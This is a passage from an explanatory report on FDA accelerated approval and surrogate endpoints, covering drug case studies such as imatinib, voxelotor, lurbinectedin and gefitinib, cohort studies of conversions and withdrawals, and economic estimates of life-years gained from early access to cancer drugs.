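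Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, proved a much better proxy. In 1996 the FDA granted accelerated approval to indinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs. An American trial then gave 1,156 people with low CD4 counts either two older drugs or the same two plus indinavir. Of those on two drugs, 11 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 6 percent of those on three. The death rates alone were 3.1 and 1.4 percent. Viral load and CD4 counts improved along with the clinical results.

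To validate viral load as a surrogate, scientists from companies, universities and government pooled their trials. In several analyses covering more than 5,000 patients, they found that patients whose viral load fell more early on had a lower risk of illness and death, according to later FDA guidance. This held across many kinds of patient. In July 1997 an advisory panel endorsed the surrogate. The panel's chair, Scott Hammer, called the data "extraordinarily strong" but still insisted on follow-up studies, Seachrist reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld.

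The FDA could then grant regular approval based on viral load, less than five years after it wrote the 1992 rule. HIV was a favourable case for testing a proxy because the virus causes the disease, the drugs work by suppressing it, and many trials were under way in patients who fell ill quickly enough for researchers to check the proxy against illness.

### Imatinib

In most people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, two chromosomes have swapped pieces. The swap creates an abnormal protein that makes white blood cells multiply, and imatinib blocks that protein. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in May 2001, after single-arm trials in which blood counts returned to normal and cells with the abnormal chromosome became much rarer.

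The confirmatory trial, IRIS, randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to the best existing treatment, interferon plus the chemotherapy drug cytarabine. After 18 months, doctors found no cells with the abnormal chromosome in bone marrow samples from 76 percent of the imatinib group, compared with 14 percent of the comparison group. About 97 percent of the imatinib group had not progressed to the advanced stages of the disease, compared with about 92 percent of the comparison group.

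IRIS could not cleanly compare survival, because about two-thirds of the interferon group switched to imatinib, usually within a year. About 83 percent of patients assigned to imatinib were alive after ten years, whereas typical survival with earlier treatments had been around five or six years. Historical comparisons are often unreliable because patients and care change over time, but those changes are unlikely to explain so large a difference. More patients would have died if regulators had waited for a survival result before approving imatinib.

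Like viral load, imatinib's surrogate had the advantage of measuring the cause of the disease. The surrogates in the next three examples missed something important about the drug.

### PI3K inhibitors

PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that some blood cancers need to grow. Between 2014 and 2021 the FDA granted four of them accelerated approval for slow-growing lymphomas, because tumours shrank in roughly 40 to 60 percent of patients in single-arm trials.

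The randomised trials were less encouraging. The DUO trial compared duvelisib with an older antibody treatment in 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a closely related lymphoma. Duvelisib delayed the cancer's progression, with median progression-free survival of 13.3 months against 9.9 on the antibody, and in 2018 the FDA gave it regular approval for these cancers. With five years of follow-up, however, median overall survival was 52.3 months on duvelisib and 63.3 on the antibody. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that duvelisib helped patients live longer.

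The pattern recurred in a trial of umbralisib in 421 leukaemia patients. Umbralisib plus an antibody raised median progression-free survival from 17.9 to 31.9 months, but more patients on the combination died. The maker of idelalisib had already stopped several trials in 2016 because of excess deaths, many from infections.

These drugs shrank tumours, but they also caused serious infections and inflammation of the lungs, liver and bowel. These side effects probably cancelled out the benefit for some patients, as heart damage did for the hypothetical Velorin. This is hard to detect in a single-arm trial, because very ill patients also die without the drug. In April 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers should need randomised trials. By the end of 2023 companies had given up all four drugs' accelerated approvals for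 lymphoma.

### Voxelotor

Sickle cell disease makes red blood cells stiff and curved. These cells block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain, and break down early, causing anaemia. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, bind it more tightly, which helps the cells keep their shape.

In a trial of 274 patients, haemoglobin rose by more than one gram per decilitre in 51 percent of those on the full dose and 7 percent of those on placebo. The drug did not clearly reduce painful attacks. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2019 because of the rise in haemoglobin. Some haematologists had warned that if haemoglobin holds oxygen more tightly, it might release less to the body, in which case a higher haemoglobin level could be misleading.

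The confirmatory trial of voxelotor enrolled 236 children at raised risk of stroke. Its main measure was the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries, itself a surrogate for stroke. According to the European Medicines Agency, eight children on voxelotor died, compared with two on placebo. Eight more patients died in a separate trial of 88 with leg ulcers. Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024, citing deaths and painful attacks.

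There were few deaths, and some were from infections such as malaria, so nobody has established how the drug could have caused them. But no trial had shown a benefit to patients that would justify the risk. The confirmatory trial's official endpoint was only another surrogate, so the trial was useful mainly because it had a placebo group whose deaths could be compared with those among patients on the drug.

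### Lurbinectedin

Lurbinectedin, sold as Zepzelca, received accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had returned after chemotherapy. In a single-arm trial of 105 patients, tumours had shrunk in about 35 percent, and these responses lasted a median of about five months. In the first randomised trial, reported later that year, a lower dose combined with another chemotherapy drug did not extend survival. The approval remained in force while the companies ran a second trial, LAGOON.

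LAGOON randomly assigned 724 patients to one of three treatments. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, announced these results in June:

| Treatment | Median survival | Death rate relative to standard chemotherapy (95% confidence interval) | Severe side effects from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurbinectedin alone | 8.7 months | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 35% |
| Lower dose plus irinotecan | 10.9 months | 0.90 (0.73 to 1.12) | 63% |
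| Standard chemotherapy | 10.7 months | 1 | 64% |

A relative death rate above 1 means patients died faster than those on standard chemotherapy. The interval for lurbinectedin alone includes 1, so the trial didn't prove the drug shortened lives, but it gave no reason to think it lengthened them. Patients did have far fewer severe side effects, which some might value even at the risk of a slightly shorter life.

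Jazz pointed out that LAGOON, unlike the original trial, included patients with a history of cancer in the brain or spinal cord, and that the comparison group did better than past patients had. Among patients whose cancer had spread there, median survival was much shorter on lurbinectedin alone than on standard chemotherapy, at 7.1 months against 10.3. But even among the other patients, it was 9.6 months on lurbinectedin and 10.7 on chemotherapy. The comparison group's better-than-expected survival is also a reason to distrust single-arm trials, whose results can be compared only with those of past patients.

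The FDA withdrew this approval on 30 September 2026, less than four months after the announcement (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). By then the drug had been on sale for this use for more than six years.

Lurbinectedin remains approved for a different use, as maintenance treatment alongside an immunotherapy drug after initial chemotherapy. A randomised trial found that adding it at this stage cut the risk of death by 27 percent, even though the drug failed at another stage of the disease.

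### Gefitinib and the patients hidden in the average

Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a protein on the surface of cells that can drive tumour growth. In May 2003 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced lung cancer after other treatments had failed. The evidence was weak, since tumours had shrunk in only 15 of 142 patients (about 11 percent) and two large trials had already found no benefit from adding gefitinib to chemotherapy. But some of the responses were dramatic, and they were more common in women and people who had never smoked.

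The confirmatory trial, ISEL, randomly assigned 1,692 patients to gefitinib or placebo. Tumours shrank in 8 percent of the gefitinib group and 1 percent of the placebo group, but median survival was 5.6 months with gefitinib and 5.1 months with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. In June 2005 the FDA restricted the drug largely to patients who were already benefiting from it.

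By then researchers knew why a few patients did so well. In April 2004 a team in Boston reported EGFR mutations in the tumours of eight of nine patients who had responded to gefitinib and none of seven who had not. The mutations made the tumours depend on EGFR, and most patients did not have them.

A later trial in East Asia, IPASS, showed how much this mattered. It compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients, nearly all of whom had never smoked. Among those known to have EGFR mutations, tumours shrank in 71 percent on gefitinib and 47 percent on chemotherapy, and gefitinib roughly halved the rate at which patients' cancers grew or they died. Among those known not to have the mutations, tumours shrank in only 1 percent on gefitinib, compared with 24 percent on chemotherapy, and the rate of cancer growth or death was nearly three times as high on gefitinib. In 2015 the FDA approved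 gefitinib again, this time only for patients with certain EGFR mutations.

A simple example shows how ISEL could miss this. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the mutation, and gefitinib gives each of them ten more months but does nothing for the others. The average gain across all 1,000 is one month, and the median hardly moves, because the patient in the middle usually doesn't have the mutation. If a regulator rejects the drug, the 100 patients with the mutation lose about 83 years of life in total. If it approves the drug for everyone, the other 900 have the side effects without any benefit, and some may give up a treatment that would have worked.

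Rejecting gefitinib in 2003 would probably have done less harm than this suggests. Erlotinib, a similar drug, won approval in November 2004 after a trial in unselected patients showed that it extended survival. American patients with the mutation would have gone without either drug for about 18 months, unless they could get one through a trial or a special-access programme. The Boston researchers had patients from such a programme, so the discovery of the mutations didn't depend entirely on approval. The greater danger was that companies would abandon the whole class of drugs because the average result looked poor.

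When a patient's tumour shrank dramatically, it was a sign that gefitinib suited that patient, even though the overall response rate did not predict longer survival for the whole group. After a failed confirmatory trial, it is therefore worth studying the patients who responded before abandoning the drug. Researchers should still test any explanation in a new trial, because searching enough subgroups will usually turn up one that did well by chance.

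### How bone density earned acceptance

People with denser bones have fewer fractures, so bone density once looked like an obvious surrogate for fractures. When researchers gave 202 women with osteoporosis either fluoride or a placebo for four years, fluoride raised bone density by 35 percent in the lower spine and 12 percent in the neck of the thigh bone. But it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and other fractures became more common. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), a review of several trials, reached much the same conclusion. According to the Institute for Progress, fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle.

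SABRE, the project that revived the surrogate, began in 2013. The academics who started it planned to pool individual records from 50 randomised trials with more than 150,000 participants. They told the institute that obtaining the data took longer than analysing it. Some records had changed hands in mergers, and each transfer needed its own legal agreement. The project had about $2 million, including a grant from the National Dairy Council, for more than a decade of work. A single large fracture trial often costs more than $500 million.

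Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, describe one of the main analyses, covering 22 placebo-controlled trials and 122,235 people. Treating each trial as one data point, they calculated r², the share of the variation in fracture reduction between trials that differences in bone density can account for. They also worked out how much a drug must raise density, compared with placebo, before they could confidently predict fewer fractures. These are the results after 24 months of treatment:

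| Type of fracture | r² | Gain in density needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.73 | 1.43% |
| Outside the spine | 0.53 | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.41 | 3.07% |

Researchers often treat an r² above 0.65 as strong evidence for a surrogate. Bone density meets that threshold for spinal fractures but not for hip fractures, which are among the most dangerous. At 12 months, r² was lower, at 0.59 for spinal fractures and 0.27 for hip fractures, so measuring sooner would have made the surrogate less reliable. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025), another SABRE analysis, found that the relationship applied across different trial designs and types of drug.

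The *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health submitted to the FDA on SABRE's behalf, proposed requiring a gain in bone density large enough to make success in a fracture trial almost certain. It suggested a probability well above 95 percent, perhaps as high as 99.9 percent. Accelerated approval has a much lower standard, requiring only that a proxy be "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit.

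On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate. Companies can use it in final-stage trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The Institute for Progress estimates that such trials could need 500 to 1,000 patients, compared with 10,000 to 16,000 for a typical fracture trial.

Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, explains that SABRE compared groups in trials, so its results don't show that a particular woman whose density rises will avoid a fracture. Kawaguchi also warns that a drug with a truly new mechanism may need additional evidence. None of the 22 trials tested fluoride, which raised bone density near the hip by 12 percent, several times what the table requires. The Institute for Progress thinks today's animal tests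 would stop such a drug before it reached patients. An AI-designed drug that affects bone in an unfamiliar way would need the same scrutiny.

Smaller trials are also more likely to miss rare harms. Odanacatib, one of the drugs in SABRE's data, reduced fractures, but Merck abandoned it after a trial of more than 16,000 women revealed a higher risk of stroke. A trial of 1,000 women would probably have missed that risk.

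### When patients switch to the new drug

Defenders of surrogates object that survival trials can understate the benefit of good drugs. Suppose a drug adds six months of life whether patients take it early or late. If half the comparison group switches to it after their cancer grows, that group gains three months on average, and the trial shows only half the true benefit. Something like this happened in IPASS, where median survival among patients with EGFR mutations was about 22 months in both groups because most of those who started on chemotherapy later took gefitinib or a similar drug.

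Switching between treatments makes small or absent survival gains much harder to interpret. But it normally makes the groups more alike, so it can hide harm as well as benefit, and it is a poor explanation for a trial such as CAST, in which patients on the new drug died sooner. In *Concorde*, 418 of the 872 people in the deferred group eventually took AZT, but the group spent only 16 percent of its time before illness on the drug, compared with 81 percent in the immediate group. That difference was large enough to keep the groups' CD4 counts apart for years, so switching doesn't easily explain why their health outcomes were so similar.

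Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring symptoms and quality of life before anyone switches. They can also estimate what survival would have been if nobody had switched, but those estimates rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Another option is to withhold the new drug from the comparison group until there is good evidence that it helps. That becomes difficult once the drug is on sale, because patients can get it from their own doctors and have less reason to join a trial. Enrolling most of the patients before approval avoids much of this difficulty.

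### When there are too few patients

Some diseases are so rare that a large trial is impossible, but the number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on how well the drug works. If half of untreated patients die within two years, a standard calculation shows that a trial needs about 770 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate to 40 percent. Detecting a fall to 30 percent takes about 180 patients, and a fall to 10 percent only about 34. A disease can therefore be too rare for a trial of a modestly effective drug and still have enough patients for a trial of a very effective one.

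Researchers can also keep the clinical endpoint but use existing records instead of a comparison group. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for a rare inherited brain disease that takes away children's ability to walk. The main study compared 24 treated children with records of untreated ones. The comparison was informative because untreated children decline so predictably. Such a comparison would be much less informative for a disease like small cell lung cancer, where the comparison group in the LAGOON trial lived longer than the company had expected from past results.

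For some rare diseases that progress slowly, neither approach will work in a reasonable time, and a surrogate may be the only practical choice. Surrogates are also hardest to validate in these diseases. SABRE had dozens of completed trials to pool, while a disease with a few hundred patients may never have more than two or three.

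## Cohort studies of conversion, delay and withdrawal

To measure how often accelerated approval succeeds, researchers follow every approval granted in a given period. A collection of well-known trials can't provide a reliable rate, because trials attract attention when their results are surprising. The success rates researchers report range from about a third to nearly two-thirds, mostly because they define success differently.

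### How many cancer drugs helped patients

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public FDA records to trace the 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting each indication separately. Their main results concern the 46 granted by the end of 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a drug as beneficial if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

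Twenty of the 46 met that standard, 19 did not, and 7 had no result yet. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, including all 20 that met the standard, according to the medical news site MDedge. It had therefore also converted nine of the 19 that did not. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn the other ten.

The study led to headlines such as Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024). Fewer than half of the 46 approvals had shown a benefit (20, or 43 percent), while 19 (41 percent) had results that fell short and seven had unfinished trials. Saying that 57 percent showed no benefit would wrongly count those seven as failures. Among the 39 with results, 51 percent succeeded, and the final share for all 46 will be between 43 and 59 percent, depending on the other seven.

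Some of the 19 drugs that fell short may still be useful. A trial can be too small to detect a modest gain in survival, or patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug. Some trials stop once they have shown that tumours grow more slowly, before enough patients have died to compare survival.

Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, separate drugs that failed to extend survival from drugs that nobody had tested for it. Of 392 regular and accelerated cancer approvals from 2006 to early 2023, they found a survival benefit for 125, or 32 percent. Another 109 had gone through a randomised trial that reported survival but had not shown a benefit. For 130, they found no published randomised trial that reported survival, and the remaining 28 had lost their approval. The split was similar among the 90 accelerated approvals in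 *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, where 27 had evidence of a survival benefit, 30 did not, and for 33 the answer was unknown.

A third of cancer drugs have never been properly tested for whether they extend life, so it would be wrong to say that two-thirds of them don't. When researchers tested drugs that the FDA had approved on a surrogate endpoint, only 38 out of 147 extended survival. The untested drugs may be better or worse than those, but it is more sensible to start by guessing that one in four extends survival than to assume that they all do.

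### What the FDA accepted as proof

Liu and colleagues also examined why the FDA converted 48 of the 129 approvals:

| Main evidence for conversion | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Longer overall survival | 19 |
| Longer progression-free survival | 21 |
| Response rate and how long responses lasted | 5 |
| Response rate alone | 2 |
| None: the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

The researchers count the last 29 of these, or 60 percent, as conversions that relied on surrogates. Some of this evidence was still much better than the evidence for the drugs' accelerated approval. A randomised trial showing that a drug slows a cancer's growth is more informative than a single-arm trial showing that it shrinks some tumours, and the delay may spare patients symptoms. But slower growth doesn't establish that patients live longer, and there was later no sign that those given duvelisib did.

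Conversion also ends the FDA's best opportunity to learn whether a drug benefits patients. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, a report by the American Association for Cancer Research, Cliff points out that after conversion the agency finds it harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw a drug. A company whose drug already has regular approval also has little to gain from a trial that might produce unfavorable results.

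Cancer drugs that lack evidence of a survival or quality-of-life benefit when the FDA converts them to regular approval rarely gain it later. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) followed 77 cancer approvals converted between 1992 and 2021. At conversion, 25 had evidence of a survival benefit. After a median of five more years, only 7 others had it. Nine had evidence of better quality of life at conversion, and four more gained it afterwards.

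Another problem is that the confirmatory trial often tests the drug in different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues studied, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one, most often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. According to the FDA, patients who can already get the drug are harder to recruit, so companies look for those who can't. But as lurbinectedin showed, a good result in newly diagnosed patients doesn't prove that the drug helps those who have run out of other treatments.

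### The best drugs tend to be confirmed first

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had ended in withdrawal, and 34 were still pending. The median time to conversion was 3.1 years.

Of the 102 converted approvals, 34 had shown a survival benefit. Their median time to conversion was 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the other 68. Quality of life followed the same pattern, although only 35 of the 102 trials had reported it. The researchers also graded the trials on a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life. Of the 98 confirmatory trials they could grade, 46 showed a high benefit, 29 an intermediate one and 23 a low one.

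Delay is therefore a warning sign. Within about 3.4 years, three-quarters of the drugs with a survival benefit had converted, while more than half of the others were still unconfirmed. One in three of these 102 drugs eventually converted with a survival benefit, but at most about one in five of those still unconfirmed after 3.4 years did. The seven unfinished trials in the study by Liu and colleagues had been running for much longer than that, so the final success rate in that study is probably closer to 43 percent than to 59.

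The most likely explanation is that a large benefit shows up sooner, after fewer deaths in the trial. Companies may also move faster when they expect good results. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the type of cancer. Any survival gain takes longer to appear in a slow-growing cancer, so a good drug could easily be among the slower ones.

Starting the confirmatory trial early made a bigger difference. The median time to conversion was 2.78 years when a trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. Companies that started early may have been better organised or had better drugs, so forcing every company to do so might not halve the wait. Still, a late start delays the results, and 21 of the 102 drugs went on sale with no confirmatory trial started.

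The tumour response rate at accelerated approval was barely correlated with how long confirmation took (−0.11). Drugs with a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety notice, took longer to confirm, at 4.61 years compared with 2.90 for drugs without one. Doctors deciding whether to use a newly approved drug might therefore learn more from its safety warnings and the state of its confirmatory trial than from its response rate.

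### Late trials

In 2022 the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined all 278 accelerated approvals granted by the FDA's drug centre since 1992. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date. Four were between 5 and nearly 12 years late.

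The other 69 were unfinished but on schedule, as one would expect when a programme keeps granting new approvals. The FDA argues that few drugs escape confirmation for good. Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* reports that only 6 percent of products approved at least ten years earlier were still on sale without it. Some of these were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which companies can't test in patients unless there is an outbreak. But the 6 percent would not include a drug that took nine years to fail.

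The FDA's review, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, gives a median of 3.2 years from accelerated approval to conversion. That matches the delay assumed in the earlier example of a regulator with 64 approved drugs awaiting proof. The median covers only the 139 approvals that had converted, not the drugs still waiting, so the true average wait is probably longer. The actual queue was also longer than in the example, at 104.

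### Drugs for other diseases

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) describes a study by Liu and colleagues of the 50 non-cancer products approved this way between 2013 and 2024. The products, 12 of them vaccines, were for 26 conditions.

The FDA had converted 19 of the 50 to regular approval. Nine conversions rested on clinical outcomes and ten on surrogates, and seven products used the same endpoint both times. Repeating a surrogate measurement can help rule out chance as the explanation for the first result, but it can't establish that the surrogate predicts how patients fare. That may not matter if other trials have validated the surrogate, as happened with viral load in HIV. Otherwise, the drug has regular approval even though its benefit to patients is still unconfirmed.

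Three products had lost their approval, and 28 were still waiting after a median of 3.7 years. Companies had planned to submit their confirmatory trials after a median of 4.6 years, so many of the 28 were probably not yet due. But in a study reported by the medical news site HCPLive, 93 percent of confirmatory trials for non-cancer drugs were late, compared with 46 percent for cancer drugs. The 93 percent figure covers only about 16 trials.

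### Withdrawals and what doctors do

Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. AACR describes this as a change between 2013 and 2017. The fall is welcome but probably exaggerated. The FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals includes only one granted in 2013, ibrutinib for mantle cell lymphoma, so the starting figure may rest on a single drug. And a study published in 2024 could not have included a withdrawal 9.9 years after a 2017 approval.

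There is better evidence that the FDA and companies became less patient with failed drugs. According to the FDA's analysis, the median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for accelerated approvals of all kinds granted between 1992 and 2001, and 9.7 years for those granted in the following decade. The FDA's *Withdrawn* list for cancer has 31 entries up to November 2024. None is dated between October 2013 and February 2020, and 23 are dated 2021 or later.

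Some cancer drug approvals had remained in force before 2021 even though their confirmatory trials had failed to show a benefit, so the withdrawals that year probably don't mean that the drugs had suddenly become worse. The FDA calls these "dangling" approvals and says it may keep one in place while another trial runs if patients still lack good options. The share of approvals withdrawn therefore depends on how actively the agency pursues failures as well as on how many drugs fail. An earlier FDA review of 93 cancer approvals, reported by the regulatory affairs society RAPS, found only five withdrawals. This did not show that nearly all the drugs worked, because another 37 still had unfinished trials.

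Withdrawal matters less if doctors have already stopped prescribing the drug. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a research letter by Hwang and colleagues on four withdrawn uses of three drugs (atezolizumab for breast cancer and for bladder cancer, idelalisib, and romidepsin). All three drugs remained on sale for other uses, so doctors could still prescribe them for the withdrawn ones. Among 762,752 commercially insured patients, use in three of the four cases had been rising before negative trial results or a safety warning, and later fell, though not to zero.

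Some continued use may have been reasonable. Romidepsin's confirmatory trial included several kinds of lymphoma, and there was some evidence that the drug worked in certain ones. But doctors could respond only after they saw the results. Those came 12 to 113 months after accelerated approval, and formal withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months, so the slowest drugs spent much longer awaiting trial results than awaiting withdrawal.

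### The latest counts

In mid-2026, FDA's *Ongoing* list contained 56 cancer indications with accelerated approval, and its *Verified Clinical Benefit* list contained 125 that the agency had converted to regular approval. The second list's title overstates the evidence for some of those indications, because their conversions rested on response rate.

Three more withdrawals had followed the 31 on the older list. In April the FDA removed selinexor's approval for a type of lymphoma, the first cancer withdrawal since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). The maker of tazemetostat then withdrew it for a sarcoma and a lymphoma because some patients had developed new blood cancers, the FDA announced. That makes 34 withdrawals out of 215 approvals, or about 16 percent, while 58 percent have been converted and 26 percent are pending.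 Since then, the FDA has granted at least one more accelerated approval, for a melanoma treatment in August, and has withdrawn the one for lurbinectedin.

At least 17 of the 56 pending approvals had passed the original projected date for their confirmatory trials. In some cases the FDA may still be reviewing results or may have asked for another trial. The oldest pending approval is for pralatrexate, a lymphoma drug that went on sale in 2009.

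For more than a dozen of the 56, the required study would only measure response rates more precisely. Zenocutuzumab, for example, treats pancreatic cancers with a rare genetic change. The FDA requires results from at least 50 such patients, followed for a year after their tumours respond. With so few patients, a large randomised trial may be impossible. But single-arm studies like these can't show whether a drug extends life, even if the FDA later lists its benefit as verified.

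Totals for all diseases are harder to interpret. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals up to June 2025, sometimes with separate entries for different forms of the same drug. It still described voxelotor as "Not Yet Converted" nine months after Pfizer withdrew it.

### Surrogates with no duty to confirm

All these studies start from accelerated approvals, so they miss drugs that get regular approval on a surrogate straight away. In July 2026 Shkabari and colleagues published a broader study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Al-Faruque (2026) describes in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. It covered 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers, excluding blood cancers, between 2006 and 2025. The evidence behind them changed considerably:

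| Evidence for approval | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival as main endpoint | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival as main endpoint | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate as main endpoint | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| Single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |

A little over a quarter of the 385 were accelerated approvals. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogates were regular ones, which do not require a confirmatory trial. Shkabari and colleagues therefore want the FDA to use accelerated approval more. Researchers often criticise accelerated approval, but a late confirmatory trial is better than none.

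The FDA says it has given regular approval based on response rates for certain rare cancers, for cancers that patients live with for a long time, and where a randomised trial is impractical. In the study, 60 percent of the approvals were new uses for drugs already on sale. Doctors usually know more about the harms of such drugs than about those of new drugs, but they can't assume the drugs will help in the new use. The FDA still often uses accelerated approval for entirely new cancer drugs. By its own count, it granted them 8 accelerated and 9 regular approvals in 2025.

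The trend also makes the conversion figures harder to interpret. If the FDA gave more drugs with doubtful surrogates regular approval from the start, the record of accelerated approval could improve even if no more drugs were shown to help patients.

### The missing comparison

The FDA says that accelerated approval has given patients life-saving cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner than they would otherwise have had them. The median time to conversion in the study of 102 approvals was also 3.1 years. If the FDA based its figure on time to conversion, it assumed that under a stricter rule each drug would have become available on the day it converted.

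Nobody knows whether that is true, and no cohort study can settle it, because there is no record of the same drugs under a different rule. Without accelerated approval, companies would have had a stronger reason to finish their randomised trials quickly, and patients who wanted the drugs would have had a stronger reason to join. Some good drugs might then have arrived less than 3.1 years later, while others might never have arrived because a small company ran out of money first.

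The studies also leave out drugs that the FDA turned down and those that companies never submitted, so they can estimate how many approved drugs work, but not how much the surrogate helped to select drugs that work. Suppose half of approved drugs work. The surrogate may have quadrupled the odds if only 20 percent of the candidates worked, or added nothing if half of them did.

The difference would matter a great deal if regulators received many more AI-generated candidates and only 2 percent of them worked. The surrogate that quadruples the odds would raise that share to 7.5 percent, as in the earlier table, while the useless one would leave it at 2 percent. Either surrogate could have produced the success rate of about half among past accelerated approvals.

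## Economic models of what earlier access gained and cost

A cohort study counts each approval once, whether the drug gives 20,000 people an extra year or 200 people an extra week. To estimate the benefit of early access, researchers also need to know how many patients took each drug before its confirmatory trial ended, and how much longer those patients lived. Two teams have estimated this benefit for cancer drugs in life-years, each of which is one extra year of life for one person. One estimate is about 76,000 life-years and the other is 263,000.

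### Two estimates

The smaller figure comes from *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, by Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2025). They studied 90 indications given accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, counting only patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. For each indication, early access ran from accelerated approval until conversion to regular approval, withdrawal or the end of 2020. They used insurance claims to estimate how many patients started the drug in that time, and took survival with and without it from clinical trials.

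Trials usually report median survival, so the researchers had to convert medians into years of life. They assumed a constant risk of death, which means that if the median is m months, the share of patients alive after t months is 0.5^(t/m) and average survival is about 1.44 × m months. If the hypothetical drug Velorin raised median survival from 10 months to 14, the average patient would gain 5.8 months. But the researchers stopped counting in December 2022, so for a patient who started Velorin in December 2020, they would count only 2.3 of those months.

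That cut-off makes the estimate too low. Other choices, such as counting survival gains that could be due to chance, probably make it too high. Where no survival data existed, the researchers assumed no gain. They left out side effects and quality of life.

On these assumptions, 178,708 patients gained 76,164 life-years. Medicare spent $20.1 billion more on drugs than the older treatments would have cost, or about $263,000 per life-year gained. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. About 45 percent of the patients took drugs that proved to extend survival, and 48 percent took drugs that did not. For the rest, the effect on survival is unknown.

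Ágnes Benedict and colleagues at the research firm Evidera published the larger estimate in 2024. Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the work and summarises it in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. The team combined trial results with data on how many Americans took each of 69 products between 2006 and 2022. Under alternative assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years, according to *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024), a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry group.

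The number 263,000 appears in both studies by coincidence, as dollars per life-year in the study by Naci and colleagues and as life-years in the one by Benedict and colleagues.

| | Naci and colleagues | Benedict and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Approvals from 2012 to 2020 | 2006 to 2022 |
| Patients | 178,708 in Medicare | About 911,000 across the US |
| Life-years gained | 76,164 | About 263,000 |
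| Life-years per patient | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Extra drug spending | $20.1 billion | Not estimated |

The industry-funded study's total is about three and a half times the other study's, mainly because it covers five times as many patients. It found less benefit per patient, about three and a half months compared with five.

Naci and colleagues still have serious complaints about the study by Benedict's team, which left out 47 percent of eligible indications, gave few details of the commercial database behind its patient numbers, and used some survival data from studies without randomisation. The omissions may not matter much for the average, because only 6.5 percent of patients in Medicare took drugs whose effect on survival was unknown, and leaving them out would raise the gain only from 0.43 to 0.46 years. Non-randomised data are a bigger worry, because doctors may give a new drug to fitter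 patients. The same doubt applies to *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from the drug company Genentech and Tufts Medical Center found better outcomes in everyday practice for most of the accelerated approval drugs it studied in solid tumours.

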